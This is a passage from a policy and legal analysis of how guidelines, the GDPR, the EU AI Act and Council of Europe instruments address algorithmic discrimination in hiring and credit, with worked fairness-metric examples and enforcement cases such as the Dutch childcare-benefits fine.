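The EEOC does not appear to have completed the rescission by early December 2026. An employer whose hiring software selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men therefore still formally fails the four-fifths rule. The agency is unlikely to act against that employer, however, because according to Seyfarth it intends to rely on disparate impact as little as it can. A rejected applicant can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and an agency cannot remove it.

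Losing the records of applicants' race and sex may do more lasting damage than losing the four-fifths threshold. The 1978 guidelines are part of the legal basis on which American employers collect these data, and without the data nobody can calculate the ratio that the threshold applies to. A later administration could restore the threshold quickly, but it could not recover the missing data on people who had applied in the meantime.

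A defender of the withdrawal can reply that voters elected a president who opposes these rules, and that the agency responded. This is a form of democratic control, and the EDPB is subject to much less of it. European regulators' independence from voters also makes their guidelines harder to withdraw.

Legislatures can protect a rule by putting it in a statute. Illinois did this in August 2024 with a law on AI in employment that bars employers from using postcodes to discriminate. The state's legislature can still repeal the law, but a federal agency's new chair cannot remove it, as they could remove guidance from the agency's website.

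### Whether organisations follow guidelines

Cookie banners are among the few practices that researchers can check from outside, because anyone can open a website. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and four colleagues checked 680 banners on popular British websites against three minimal conditions they derived from European law: visitors must actively consent, refusing must be as easy as accepting, and no box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% met all three, almost two years after the Working Party finished its guidelines on consent.

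This low compliance suggests that publishing guidelines is not enough to ensure that they are followed, though compliance might have been even lower without them. Cookie banners are also an unfavourable case, because websites earn money from tracking and regulators had fined few of them by then.

Researchers cannot check a credit model or a hiring tool in the same way, so most of the evidence about them comes from people inside the system. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) draws on the EU governments' position, comments from stakeholders, contributions from data-protection authorities and interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. These sources help show what regulators and companies find difficult, but none of them is an audit of what companies do with personal data.

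The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Large technology companies voluntarily show the authority their planned products, and its staff recommend changes before the products launch in Europe. These reviews are separate from formal investigations.

Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services in those five years. A quarter of its contacts with companies concerned AI, and 79% of those concerned generative AI. The report has about seven pages on the legal basis for using data, about one on automated decisions, and no heading for discrimination.

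Such early advice may well work better than a published guideline. An official who sees a product before its launch can point to a particular screen or data set while it is still easy to change. But 180 products in five years is only 36 a year, and they came from large companies that chose to take part. A small lender that buys a credit model from a supplier cannot count on such advice and will have to read the guidelines.

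The Irish report also does not show how much the guidelines contributed. Suppose a company shows the authority a chatbot and then changes how it stores conversations. It may have followed an EDPB guideline, the official's advice, or a plan it had already made. It may also have been thinking of the €530.77 million in fines that the same authority imposed in 2025. The authority is also reporting on its own work, which gives it a reason to stress the successes.

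Researchers would need a comparison group to isolate the effect of a guideline. For example, if the share of shops deleting their camera footage within 72 hours had risen from 30% before the EDPB issued its guidelines to 60% afterwards, the guidelines might have caused the increase. But the GDPR had also just begun to apply, and manufacturers might have shortened the default storage period on their cameras. The EDPB issued its guidelines for the whole EU at once, so no member state could serve as a control.

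National guidance would make a better test, since authorities publish it at different times. If the share rose from 30% to 60% in a country with new guidance and from 30% to 50% in a similar country without it, the guidance could plausibly account for ten of the thirty percentage points. Researchers would need figures from both countries for the years before publication, and a regulator could help by collecting them before it issues guidance.

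The US EEOC's withdrawal of its guidance in January 2025 allows the same test in reverse. If employers tested their hiring tools because of the guidance, some should have stopped after that. But even a clear drop in testing would be hard to interpret, because an employer might stop because it lacks instructions or because it no longer expects the agency to sue.

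## Where discrimination differs from data protection

A company's lawyer must judge whether a practice is "appropriate and necessary" under discrimination law and, similarly, whether a use of data is "necessary" or "fair" under data-protection law. Guidelines have made the data-protection terms easier to apply to shop cameras and employees' consent, so it seems reasonable to hope they could do the same for discrimination law. But the two laws cover different things, bias is hard to test without sensitive data, experts disagree about which outcomes are fair, and the bodies that enforce discrimination law are mostly weaker.

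### What each law covers

Data-protection law applies only to information about identifiable people, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a predictive model generally doesn't relate to identifiable people. For example, a model might contain the finding that 80% of the people in postcode 10017 pay their bills late, which isn't about anyone in particular. The law covers the customer records a supplier used to build the model, and a bank's use of the model to assess someone, but not the finding itself.

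Discrimination law does not have this gap. A policy of refusing everyone in 10017 is a "provision, criterion or practice" whether or not it contains personal data, and the definition includes practices that "would" put a group at a disadvantage. In *Feryn* (2008), the Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) cites the judgment as confirmation that discrimination can exist without an identified victim. A guideline on discrimination could therefore cover a bank's lending criteria before the first customer applies.

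In other respects discrimination law is narrower. The GDPR applies the same principles to hiring and lending, whereas the EU's equality directives protect different people in different fields:

| Characteristic | Employment | Goods and services, such as loans |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered |
| Sex | Covered | Covered |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered | Not covered |

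An EU guideline on hiring software could cover all of these characteristics, but one on credit scoring could cover only ethnic origin and sex. Some national laws go further, so a national guideline might be able to cover more.

Some groups have no protection in either field. Users of a certain browser who are charged more by an online shop are one example, and poor people are a more realistic one. People in a poor neighbourhood with many burglaries may pay more for house insurance because the risk there is higher. Many statutes do not treat a person's financial position as a protected characteristic, and *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2026) still lists this among the weak points of discrimination law. A guideline cannot add poverty or browser choice to a statute's list of protected characteristics.

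How much this matters depends on how the legislature writes the list of protected grounds. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or property, and ends its list with "other status". With an open list like this, a guideline could explain which new groupings count. Article 14 mainly binds states, so it would not help the insurance customer much, but a legislature could put similar words into a statute for companies. The regulator would then have considerable power to decide whom the law protects, which is a bigger decision than how long a shop may keep its camera footage.

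Data-protection law may help some of these people in the meantime, because its fairness principle is not limited to a list of protected groups. If the shop links the browser to an identifiable customer, an authority could ask whether the higher price is a fair use of that customer's data. This is only a possibility, and an insurer that charges by risk would have a strong defence.

### Ethnic data for testing a model

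To check whether its model refuses one ethnic group more often, a bank must know or estimate who belongs to that group. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used for identification. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) compares this list with the characteristics in the United Kingdom's Equality Act and finds that it omits age, sex and marital status. A bank can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

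Two of the exceptions look useful. One is explicit consent, but job applicants can rarely refuse freely, and the borrowers who agree may differ from those who don't. The other is a law that serves a substantial public interest. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that EU law then had no specific exemption for detecting bias. Data protection authorities could not create one through guidelines, because an exemption requires legislation.

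The AI Act of 2024 created the exemption in Article 10(5). *It's complicated* (2025) describes it as an attempt to resolve the tension between removing bias and protecting data. The exemption covered only "providers", the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring and credit. "Deployers", the organisations that use the systems, could not rely on it. If a bank bought its credit model, the supplier could use ethnic data to test the model but had no applicants to collect the data from, and the bank that dealt with the applicants could not use the exemption.

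In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the exemption to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a document published by the Council of the EU. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in January 2026. As the National Law Review reports, they wanted such testing to remain "strictly necessary" and its scope to be clearly limited. The legislature largely combined the two positions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a:

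| Who wants to test for bias | Under Article 10(5) | Under Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | May use sensitive data if strictly necessary | The same |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No exemption | May use them if strictly necessary and the bias is likely to cause serious harm |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No exemption | The same as for deployers of high-risk systems |

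"Serious harm" here is shorthand for an effect on health or safety, a negative impact on fundamental rights, or unlawful discrimination. According to the preamble, bias can also result from what deployers do and can arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and companies can use it before the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

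Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
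- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) applied the original version of these conditions to recruitment. A company that met them could probably use applicants' ethnic origin to correct a bias, but would break both the AI Act and the GDPR if it then used the data for anything else.

The bank with unequal approval rates can now test its own model, but Article 4a does not give it the data. The bank must ask applicants for their ethnic origin or estimate it, perhaps from names. The Council of Europe's 2021 recommendation on profiling would allow such estimates only under a law with safeguards, and Article 4a probably qualifies.

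The conditions on sharing and deleting data could cause trouble. If the bank finds a bias, the supplier may have to repair the model, but the bank can share only its results, not the ethnic data. Read literally, the condition also shuts out an independent auditor. Deleting the data protects applicants' privacy but could destroy evidence. American employers have had to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group. A European applicant who sues after two years, however, may find that the bank has kept only a summary that nobody can check.

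A guideline could usefully explain whether an auditor under contract is another "party" and what a bank should keep after it deletes the data. But permitting the test required a statute. Article 4a also does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so a bank that prefers not to know can still choose not to test.

### Equal errors and unequal approvals

Suppose the bank has the data and has to decide what to compare. Half of the applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only a fifth of those in group B. In both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. For every 100 applicants from each group, the results are:

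| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay but get a loan | 5 | 8 |
| All approvals | 45 | 24 |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 89% | 67% |

By one measure the model treats the two groups equally, because a reliable borrower has an 80% chance of a loan in either group and an unreliable one has a 10% chance. By another it disadvantages group B, whose approval rate is only 0.53 times group A's, far below the 0.8 threshold of the American four-fifths rule. By a third it favours group B, because one in three of that group's approved borrowers will default, compared with one in nine in group A.

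This is not a flaw that better engineering would remove. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good borrowers the model approves, and *f* the share of bad ones it approves. The group's approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which equals *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is therefore:

(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*t* − *f*) = (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21

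The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often or if the model's predictions do not separate borrowers who will repay from those who will not. Improving the model widens the gap. A flawless model would approve 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

The bank could equalise the approval rates instead, but this would leave somebody worse off. If it approved 45 people from group B, at least 25 would default, because only 20 members of that group would repay, and default harms the borrower as well as the bank. If it instead cut group A's approvals from 45 to 24 by withdrawing 21 at random, a reliable borrower in group A would have about a 43% chance of a loan, compared with 80% in group B.

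The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It does not use skin colour as an input. ProPublica found in 2016 that its predictions were right 61% of the time, but that it labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. White defendants who did reoffend were more often labelled lower risk. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true, just as the bank's model can have equal error rates and unequal approval rates.

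Choosing one measure for a guideline would therefore be a political choice. If the guideline required equal error rates, group B would still get about half as many loans as group A. If it required equal approval rates, other borrowers or the bank would pay for the difference. The share of each group that would repay can also depend on how banks treated that group in the past. If banks charged group B higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted, and a measure that takes the default rate as given perpetuates the effects of that treatment.

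European law does not clearly choose a measure either, though the definition of indirect discrimination has room for more than one. The gap between 45 and 24 is a reason to suspect a "particular disadvantage", which the bank could then try to justify with the repayment figures. A judge would therefore consider the gap first and repayment second, but the definition does not settle how much weight repayment should get. The AI Act is not much help. According to *It's complicated*, the Act's provision on preventing bias in high-risk systems is aimed at the data that go into them, while another provision covers biased outputs from systems that keep learning after their release.

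Data protection authorities also regularly make political choices. When the EDPB decided that keeping camera footage for more than 72 hours needs extra justification, it weighed the interests of shopkeepers against those of passers-by, and no parliament voted on the number. But most people are sometimes customers and sometimes passers-by, and a shopkeeper with a good reason can keep the footage longer. A fairness measure, by contrast, divides people into groups that gain or lose loans, and people usually cannot move from one group to the other.

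A regulator could avoid the choice by requiring banks to report all three measures for each group. Parliament, or a court in a particular case, would then decide which one to apply. The right measure may also vary between sectors, as Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests when he discusses wrong predictions. A false alarm can lead to an arrest in criminal justice but only to a badly chosen advertisement online, so a guideline for the police should probably give more weight to false alarms than one for advertisers.

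### Equality bodies and data protection authorities

The natural candidates to write guidelines on discrimination and check whether companies follow them are the equality bodies, the national institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims. All EU member states have them, but many lack the resources, independence and powers they need, according to Directive 2024/1499. The same is true of bodies that deal with sex discrimination at work, according to the text of Directive 2024/1500 published by the Council of the EU.

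The two directives set minimum standards, which member states had to put into national law by 19 June 2026. Equinet's *Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024) calls binding legislation "a major step". Equinet is the European network of equality bodies, so it has an interest in stronger ones, but the directives do add a good deal. Even so, an equality body that has only the minimum is weaker than a data protection authority:

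| | Data protection authority | Equality body with the minimum powers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | May not take instructions | May not take instructions, but may be part of a ministry if there are safeguards |
| Investigation | Can enter premises, audit, and demand access to systems | Can obtain the information and documents it needs, unless the state gives this task to another body |
| Result | Binding orders and large fines | A binding decision or only an opinion, as the state chooses, with no required power to fine |
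| Court action | Can bring infringements before the courts | Can submit observations and take at least one further role, such as suing for a victim |
| European level | The EDPB issues guidelines and settles disputes | No EU board |

The power to obtain documents matters most for AI, because the applicant rarely has the evidence. With approval figures from the bank, an equality body could establish a presumption of discrimination, which the bank would then have to disprove. But the equality body may need someone who can run a model as well as read documents about it. Member states must provide the necessary "human, technical and financial resources". The preamble says these should enable the bodies to assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law, but it doesn't specify how many engineers or how much funding that requires.

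The GDPR similarly requires member states to give data protection authorities the resources they need, yet most of these authorities told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they were short of staff and money. It will take time to learn whether equality bodies are better resourced. Each must publish its budget and staffing every year, but member states do not have to report to the Commission on how the directives work until June 2031.

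Equality bodies also depend on people knowing that they exist. In an EU survey cited in the directive, 71% of respondents from ethnic or immigrant minorities knew of no organisation that supports victims of discrimination. An equality body can open an inquiry on its own initiative, which is the better approach when people do not know that a credit model has discriminated against them.

Without an EU board, nobody is responsible for giving "particular disadvantage" a common interpretation. National equality bodies may publish guidance, but a bank operating in ten countries could face ten different versions. Equinet can help its members coordinate, but the directives do not give it the power to adopt guidelines or settle disagreements.

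This difference is fairly easy to remove. The Article 29 Working Party was only an advisory group when it wrote the opinions on cameras and employment, and its members came from existing national authorities. The EU could create a similar group of equality bodies without giving it the EDPB's power to make binding decisions. The directives already require equality bodies to have ways of cooperating with other public bodies, and the preamble names data protection authorities among them. A joint guideline would combine the equality bodies' knowledge of discrimination with the data protection authorities' experience of inspecting computer systems.

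### When data protection authorities acted on discrimination

Data protection authorities have sometimes dealt with discrimination. In November 2021 the Dutch authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax administration's handling of childcare benefits. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications each month for the risk that they were incorrect. Staff then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it could raise the score and lead to a check.

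The tax administration also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014 it searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013 and found 6,074 people. Another search covered 363 Bulgarian applicants. From late May 2018 to mid-February 2019 it ran 213 searches and retrieved applicants' nationality in every one.

The authority needed no special law on AI. The GDPR requires organisations to process data fairly, and the authority reasoned that processing which violates the ban on discrimination cannot be fair. It then applied a four-part test drawn from human-rights law:

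1. The people concerned are in sufficiently similar situations.
2. The organisation treats them differently.
3. The difference puts some of them at a disadvantage.
4. The difference has no reasonable and objective justification.

Both the risk model and the fraud searches met all four conditions. The minister accepted the findings. Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch data protection authority, said the tax administration had used an algorithm unlawfully and infringed people's right not to face discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

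In this case, data-protection law reached further than the EU's equality directives. The Racial Equality Directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, but the GDPR's principle of fairness has no such exception. The principle also applied even though staff checked the selected applications by hand, a step that might have kept the case outside Article 22.

The case was easy in one respect, because the model used nationality as an explicit indicator. The authority did not have to work out whether another variable was a proxy for it or how large a gap between groups would be acceptable. Even so, the authority took more than four years to impose the fine after receiving the first tip in April 2017, and the model kept using nationality for the first year and a half of that time. The authority fined the tax administration again in 2022, over a list of suspected fraudsters.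 According to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), an internal investigation found that staff had been told to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud.

The Italian data protection authority took a more preventive approach in the summer of 2021. It fined two food-delivery companies, Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million, over software that helped manage their riders. It ordered both to check regularly that their algorithms did not produce wrong or discriminatory results. Foodinho also had to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings customers and restaurants gave riders. If a customer gives a foreign rider a bad rating out of prejudice, software that uses ratings to distribute work may offer that rider fewer deliveries.

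The Italian authority could order these checks without first proving that the software disadvantaged a particular group, so the approach is useful where nobody has figures on such effects yet. But a company that must look for discriminatory results still has to decide which results to compare. A delivery company that checked only whether its software made equally accurate predictions for Italian and foreign riders could miss a large difference in how much work each group received.

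## Guidelines on AI discrimination adopted since 2018

When Zuiderveen Borgesius made his suggestion, no European statute dealt specifically with AI. The EU now has the AI Act, which the European Commission explains in guidelines. In March 2026, the Council of Europe's governments adopted a recommendation on equality and AI. These texts are the closest so far to the combination he proposed.

The AI Act, however, resembles the EU's safety rules for toys or lifts, under which a manufacturer checks that its product meets certain requirements before selling it. It is not a discrimination law and leaves the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination unchanged, so a company can comply with the Act and still discriminate. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this about AI laws in general.

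### Practices the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. Four of the prohibitions bear on discrimination:

- Social scoring: rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.
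- Biometric categorisation: sorting individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- Crime prediction: assessing the risk that someone will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits.
- Exploitation: taking advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.

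The ban on exploitation protects poor people, whom many discrimination statutes leave out, but not from an insurer that simply charges more in their neighbourhood. The ban on crime prediction has the same weakness as the older police texts, because a force that adds one other factor to a profile can argue that it no longer relies "solely" on profiling. It probably does not cover the software that ranks Northside above Southside, since that software assesses places rather than people.

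"Unjustified or disproportionate" treatment is a broad standard. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices make it easier to apply by giving examples. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from facts that have no apparent connection with fraud, such as the nationality of an applicant's spouse. A credit score based on a customer's income and debts is normally lawful. The welfare example resembles the Dutch childcare-benefits case, although the tax administration there used the applicant's own nationality. A regulator that found a similar model today could start from the example instead of relying entirely on the GDPR's principle of fairness.

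The ban on biometric categorisation does not list sex, age or disability among the characteristics it covers, so it does not apply to a shop whose cameras sort customers by sex and age to choose advertisements. The ban also does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric data. A developer may label photographs by skin colour to check that a system works equally well for everyone, and the guidelines mention preventing discrimination as a reason for such labelling.

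### Duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, university admissions, public benefits and policing. Most of the duties fall on providers. Under Article 10, they must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output.

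A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use the system. They must describe what they will use it for, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them and how they will respond if it occurs.

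Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A bank must therefore assess its credit model, but most private employers do not have to assess their hiring software.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice. A company facing such fines will want to know when its data are "sufficiently" representative. The word "necessary" in data-protection law creates the same kind of uncertainty.

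### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the Act, including the prohibitions and the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must update them when it considers it necessary, and member states can request updates. This is close to what Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed, except that the Act sets no interval for reviewing the guidelines.

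The Commission's guidelines also come from a different kind of body. The Commission is the EU's executive and answers to the European Parliament, while the EDPB consists of independent regulators. National market surveillance authorities, not the Commission, enforce most of the Act, though the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

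On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and the Commission may update these examples. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, point out that the guidelines were due by 2 February and deal only with classification. A company can use them to find out whether the high-risk duties cover its software, but not how to meet those duties. In the general principles of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on compliance.

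According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The eight-week deadline for EDPB opinions led to quick advice on AI models, but the AI Act's deadline did not have the same effect.

These guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects market surveillance authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy advises companies that classify their systems differently from the guidelines to document their reasons. Companies treat EDPB guidelines in much the same way.

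The Commission and the EDPB have also been working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, which do not appear to be final yet. Final guidelines would especially help employers, because a hiring tool can fall under both laws and each has its own rules on explanations and human review.

### Technical standards

Companies will find many of the details in harmonised standards rather than guidelines. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, a provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but following a guideline does not create this presumption.

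The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Standardisation bodies are good at specifying how to document a data set or calculate an error rate. They have a weaker claim than a parliament, or even a regulator, to decide how often a system may reject women. If a standard set such a limit, a provider that met it would also be presumed to comply with the AI Act, although not with discrimination law. The Council of Europe recommendation asks states to ensure that civil society can take part in writing standards, but this requires people who can spend months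 on technical drafts.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, the European Union published Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the date:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
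| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay mainly to unfinished standards and other guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The GDPR's broad principles applied from May 2018 even where regulators had not yet explained them, whereas missing details helped delay the AI Act's duties by 16 months. A legislature that relies on guidelines or standards to make its law workable risks delays to the law if these are late.

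A provider that lawfully sold a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool shortly before the requirements take effect could therefore sell it for years without meeting them. The preamble does not settle whether retraining a model on new job applications counts as a significant design change.

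The regulation also gives the Commission new deadlines, including 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after their release. The duties for hiring and credit scoring begin three months later. Until then, applicants have to rely on the prohibitions, data-protection law and discrimination law.

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Committee of Ministers adopted CM/Rec(2026)1 on 4 March 2026. It is the only one of these texts devoted entirely to discrimination. It covers all AI systems, with stricter measures where the risk is greater. Its open list of protected characteristics includes property, nationality and migrant status, and the recommendation expressly recognises discrimination by proxy.

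The governments chose their verbs carefully, and the differences between them matter:

| Wording | Examples |
|---|---|
| States "should" act | Introduce impact assessments before and during use, require companies to document what they did about bias, provide effective sanctions, and fund equality bodies |
| States should "strongly encourage" companies | Test systems continuously and audit them for discrimination |
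| States "should consider" | Give equality bodies the right to obtain information and test systems, and allow victims to act collectively |
| States "are encouraged" | Provide free legal aid and review their laws on collecting equality data |

A rejected applicant would benefit most from an equality body that can test the software, a group action and free legal aid, but all three are in the weaker half of the table. Under the more promising provision on evidence, states should apply their existing rules or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof, notably where a company allegedly took no measures against bias. Combined with the duty to document such measures, this would make it risky for a company not to look for bias at all.

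The recommendation also asks states to require companies to explain the role of an AI system in a decision, and to make the decision criteria and information about the training data available to authorities. Affected people should receive this information too, where appropriate. States should maintain or consider public registers of AI systems with a significant impact on human rights, and should assess whether to impose a ban or moratorium on some uses.

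Only one paragraph of the recommendation covers sectors. Under that paragraph, states should address the acute effects of AI in fields such as education, justice, policing, employment, housing, health care, migration and banking, but it sets no separate rules for any of them. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the explanatory memorandum identifies the policy fields in which the impact may be greatest. The governments adopted the recommendation but only "took note" of the memorandum, as the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026) records, so the memorandum has less political weight.

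Governments should review their implementation of the recommendation "at regular intervals" and report to the Committee of Ministers. The recommendation sets no date and does not provide for a review of the text itself. The steering committee on anti-discrimination plans to collect examples of good practice during its current mandate, which ends in 2027.

### What the EU asked for

Eight government representatives and six independent experts drafted the recommendation, and the public could comment in March and April 2025. All EU member states had a vote, but the EU itself did not. In September 2025, the European Commission set out its objections in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). The Commission did not want the recommendation to place greater demands on companies than the AI Act does.

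Several passages in the final text correspond to the Commission's requests:

- The Commission objected to "effective measures" in four paragraphs, and the phrase does not appear in the corresponding paragraphs of the final text.
- It objected to references to "uniform standards". The governments now recommend developing "standards for discrimination audits".
- It wanted the list of sectors to stay within the AI Act's high-risk areas, or other sectors to be subject only to monitoring. The governments put media, advertising, sport and culture in a separate sentence on monitoring.

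Governments had their own reasons for flexible wording, so the Commission may not have been alone in wanting these changes, but it had considerable leverage. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the EU agreed not to object as long as nobody added measures that exceeded companies' duties under the AI Act. The EU thought the recommendation, though not binding, could influence the technical standards under the Act.

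Guidelines normally add detail to a broad law, but here the EU treated the AI Act as an upper limit on what a non-binding text could recommend. This protects companies from conflicting expectations. It serves people poorly in the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, because the AI Act does not protect them.

### Guidelines and a tool for equality bodies

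In December 2025, *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) gave equality bodies their own guidance. The EU and the Council of Europe funded the two consultants' work with the Belgian, Finnish and Portuguese equality bodies, but the guidelines do not represent either organisation's official position. They focus on the public sector and explain how equality bodies can use the AI Act in complaints, inquiries and court cases.

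An easy way for an organisation to avoid the Act would be to claim that its automated system is not "AI", for example because it does not adapt after release. Shrishak and Pénicaud urge equality bodies to treat adaptiveness as optional and to disregard which technique the system uses. They also mention concerns that the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI may cause confusion. An equality body can use this advice when a ministry refuses to answer its questions.

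The guidelines quickly went out of date because Regulation 2026/1744 revised the statute's timetable and its exception for bias testing within eight months. It also changed Article 77, so that bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company directly. The case for guidelines depends on the statute staying the same while the guidelines change, but here the statute changed and the guidelines did not.

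In September 2026 the same project published a tool for investigating cases of possible AI discrimination. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) describes it as a step-by-step method by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. A caseworker identifies the systems involved, gathers information, assesses it legally and technically, and looks for remedies. Equality bodies discussed a draft at a seminar in Brussels in April, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026).

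The tool addresses a practical weakness of equality bodies, whose staff may know discrimination law well but have never examined a computer model. However, it does not give them access to the model. It is also unclear who will keep the tool up to date, because the Council of Europe presented it at the project's closing event.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers also adopted a treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention, in May 2024. By September 2025 its signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states.

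Article 10 of the treaty covers equality. Xenidis, a specialist in European discrimination law, reads it as both a ban on discrimination and a duty to take positive steps against it. Other articles require states to provide remedies, repeatedly assess the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban some of them.

The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each state may apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures that serve the treaty's purpose. The EU implements the treaty only through the AI Act and other EU laws, so a French bank will get no new duties from it. The treaty's principles could matter more in a country without a statute on AI.

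### A CV-screening system that ranks women lower

Suppose an engineering company buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software was trained on the company's earlier hires, most of whom were men, and it ranks people who have worked part-time lower. For one vacancy, 300 men and 200 women apply. A recruiter reads only the top 100 CVs, 75 from men and 25 from women. The recruiter therefore reads the CVs of 25% of the men and 12.5% of the women, a women-to-men ratio of 0.5.

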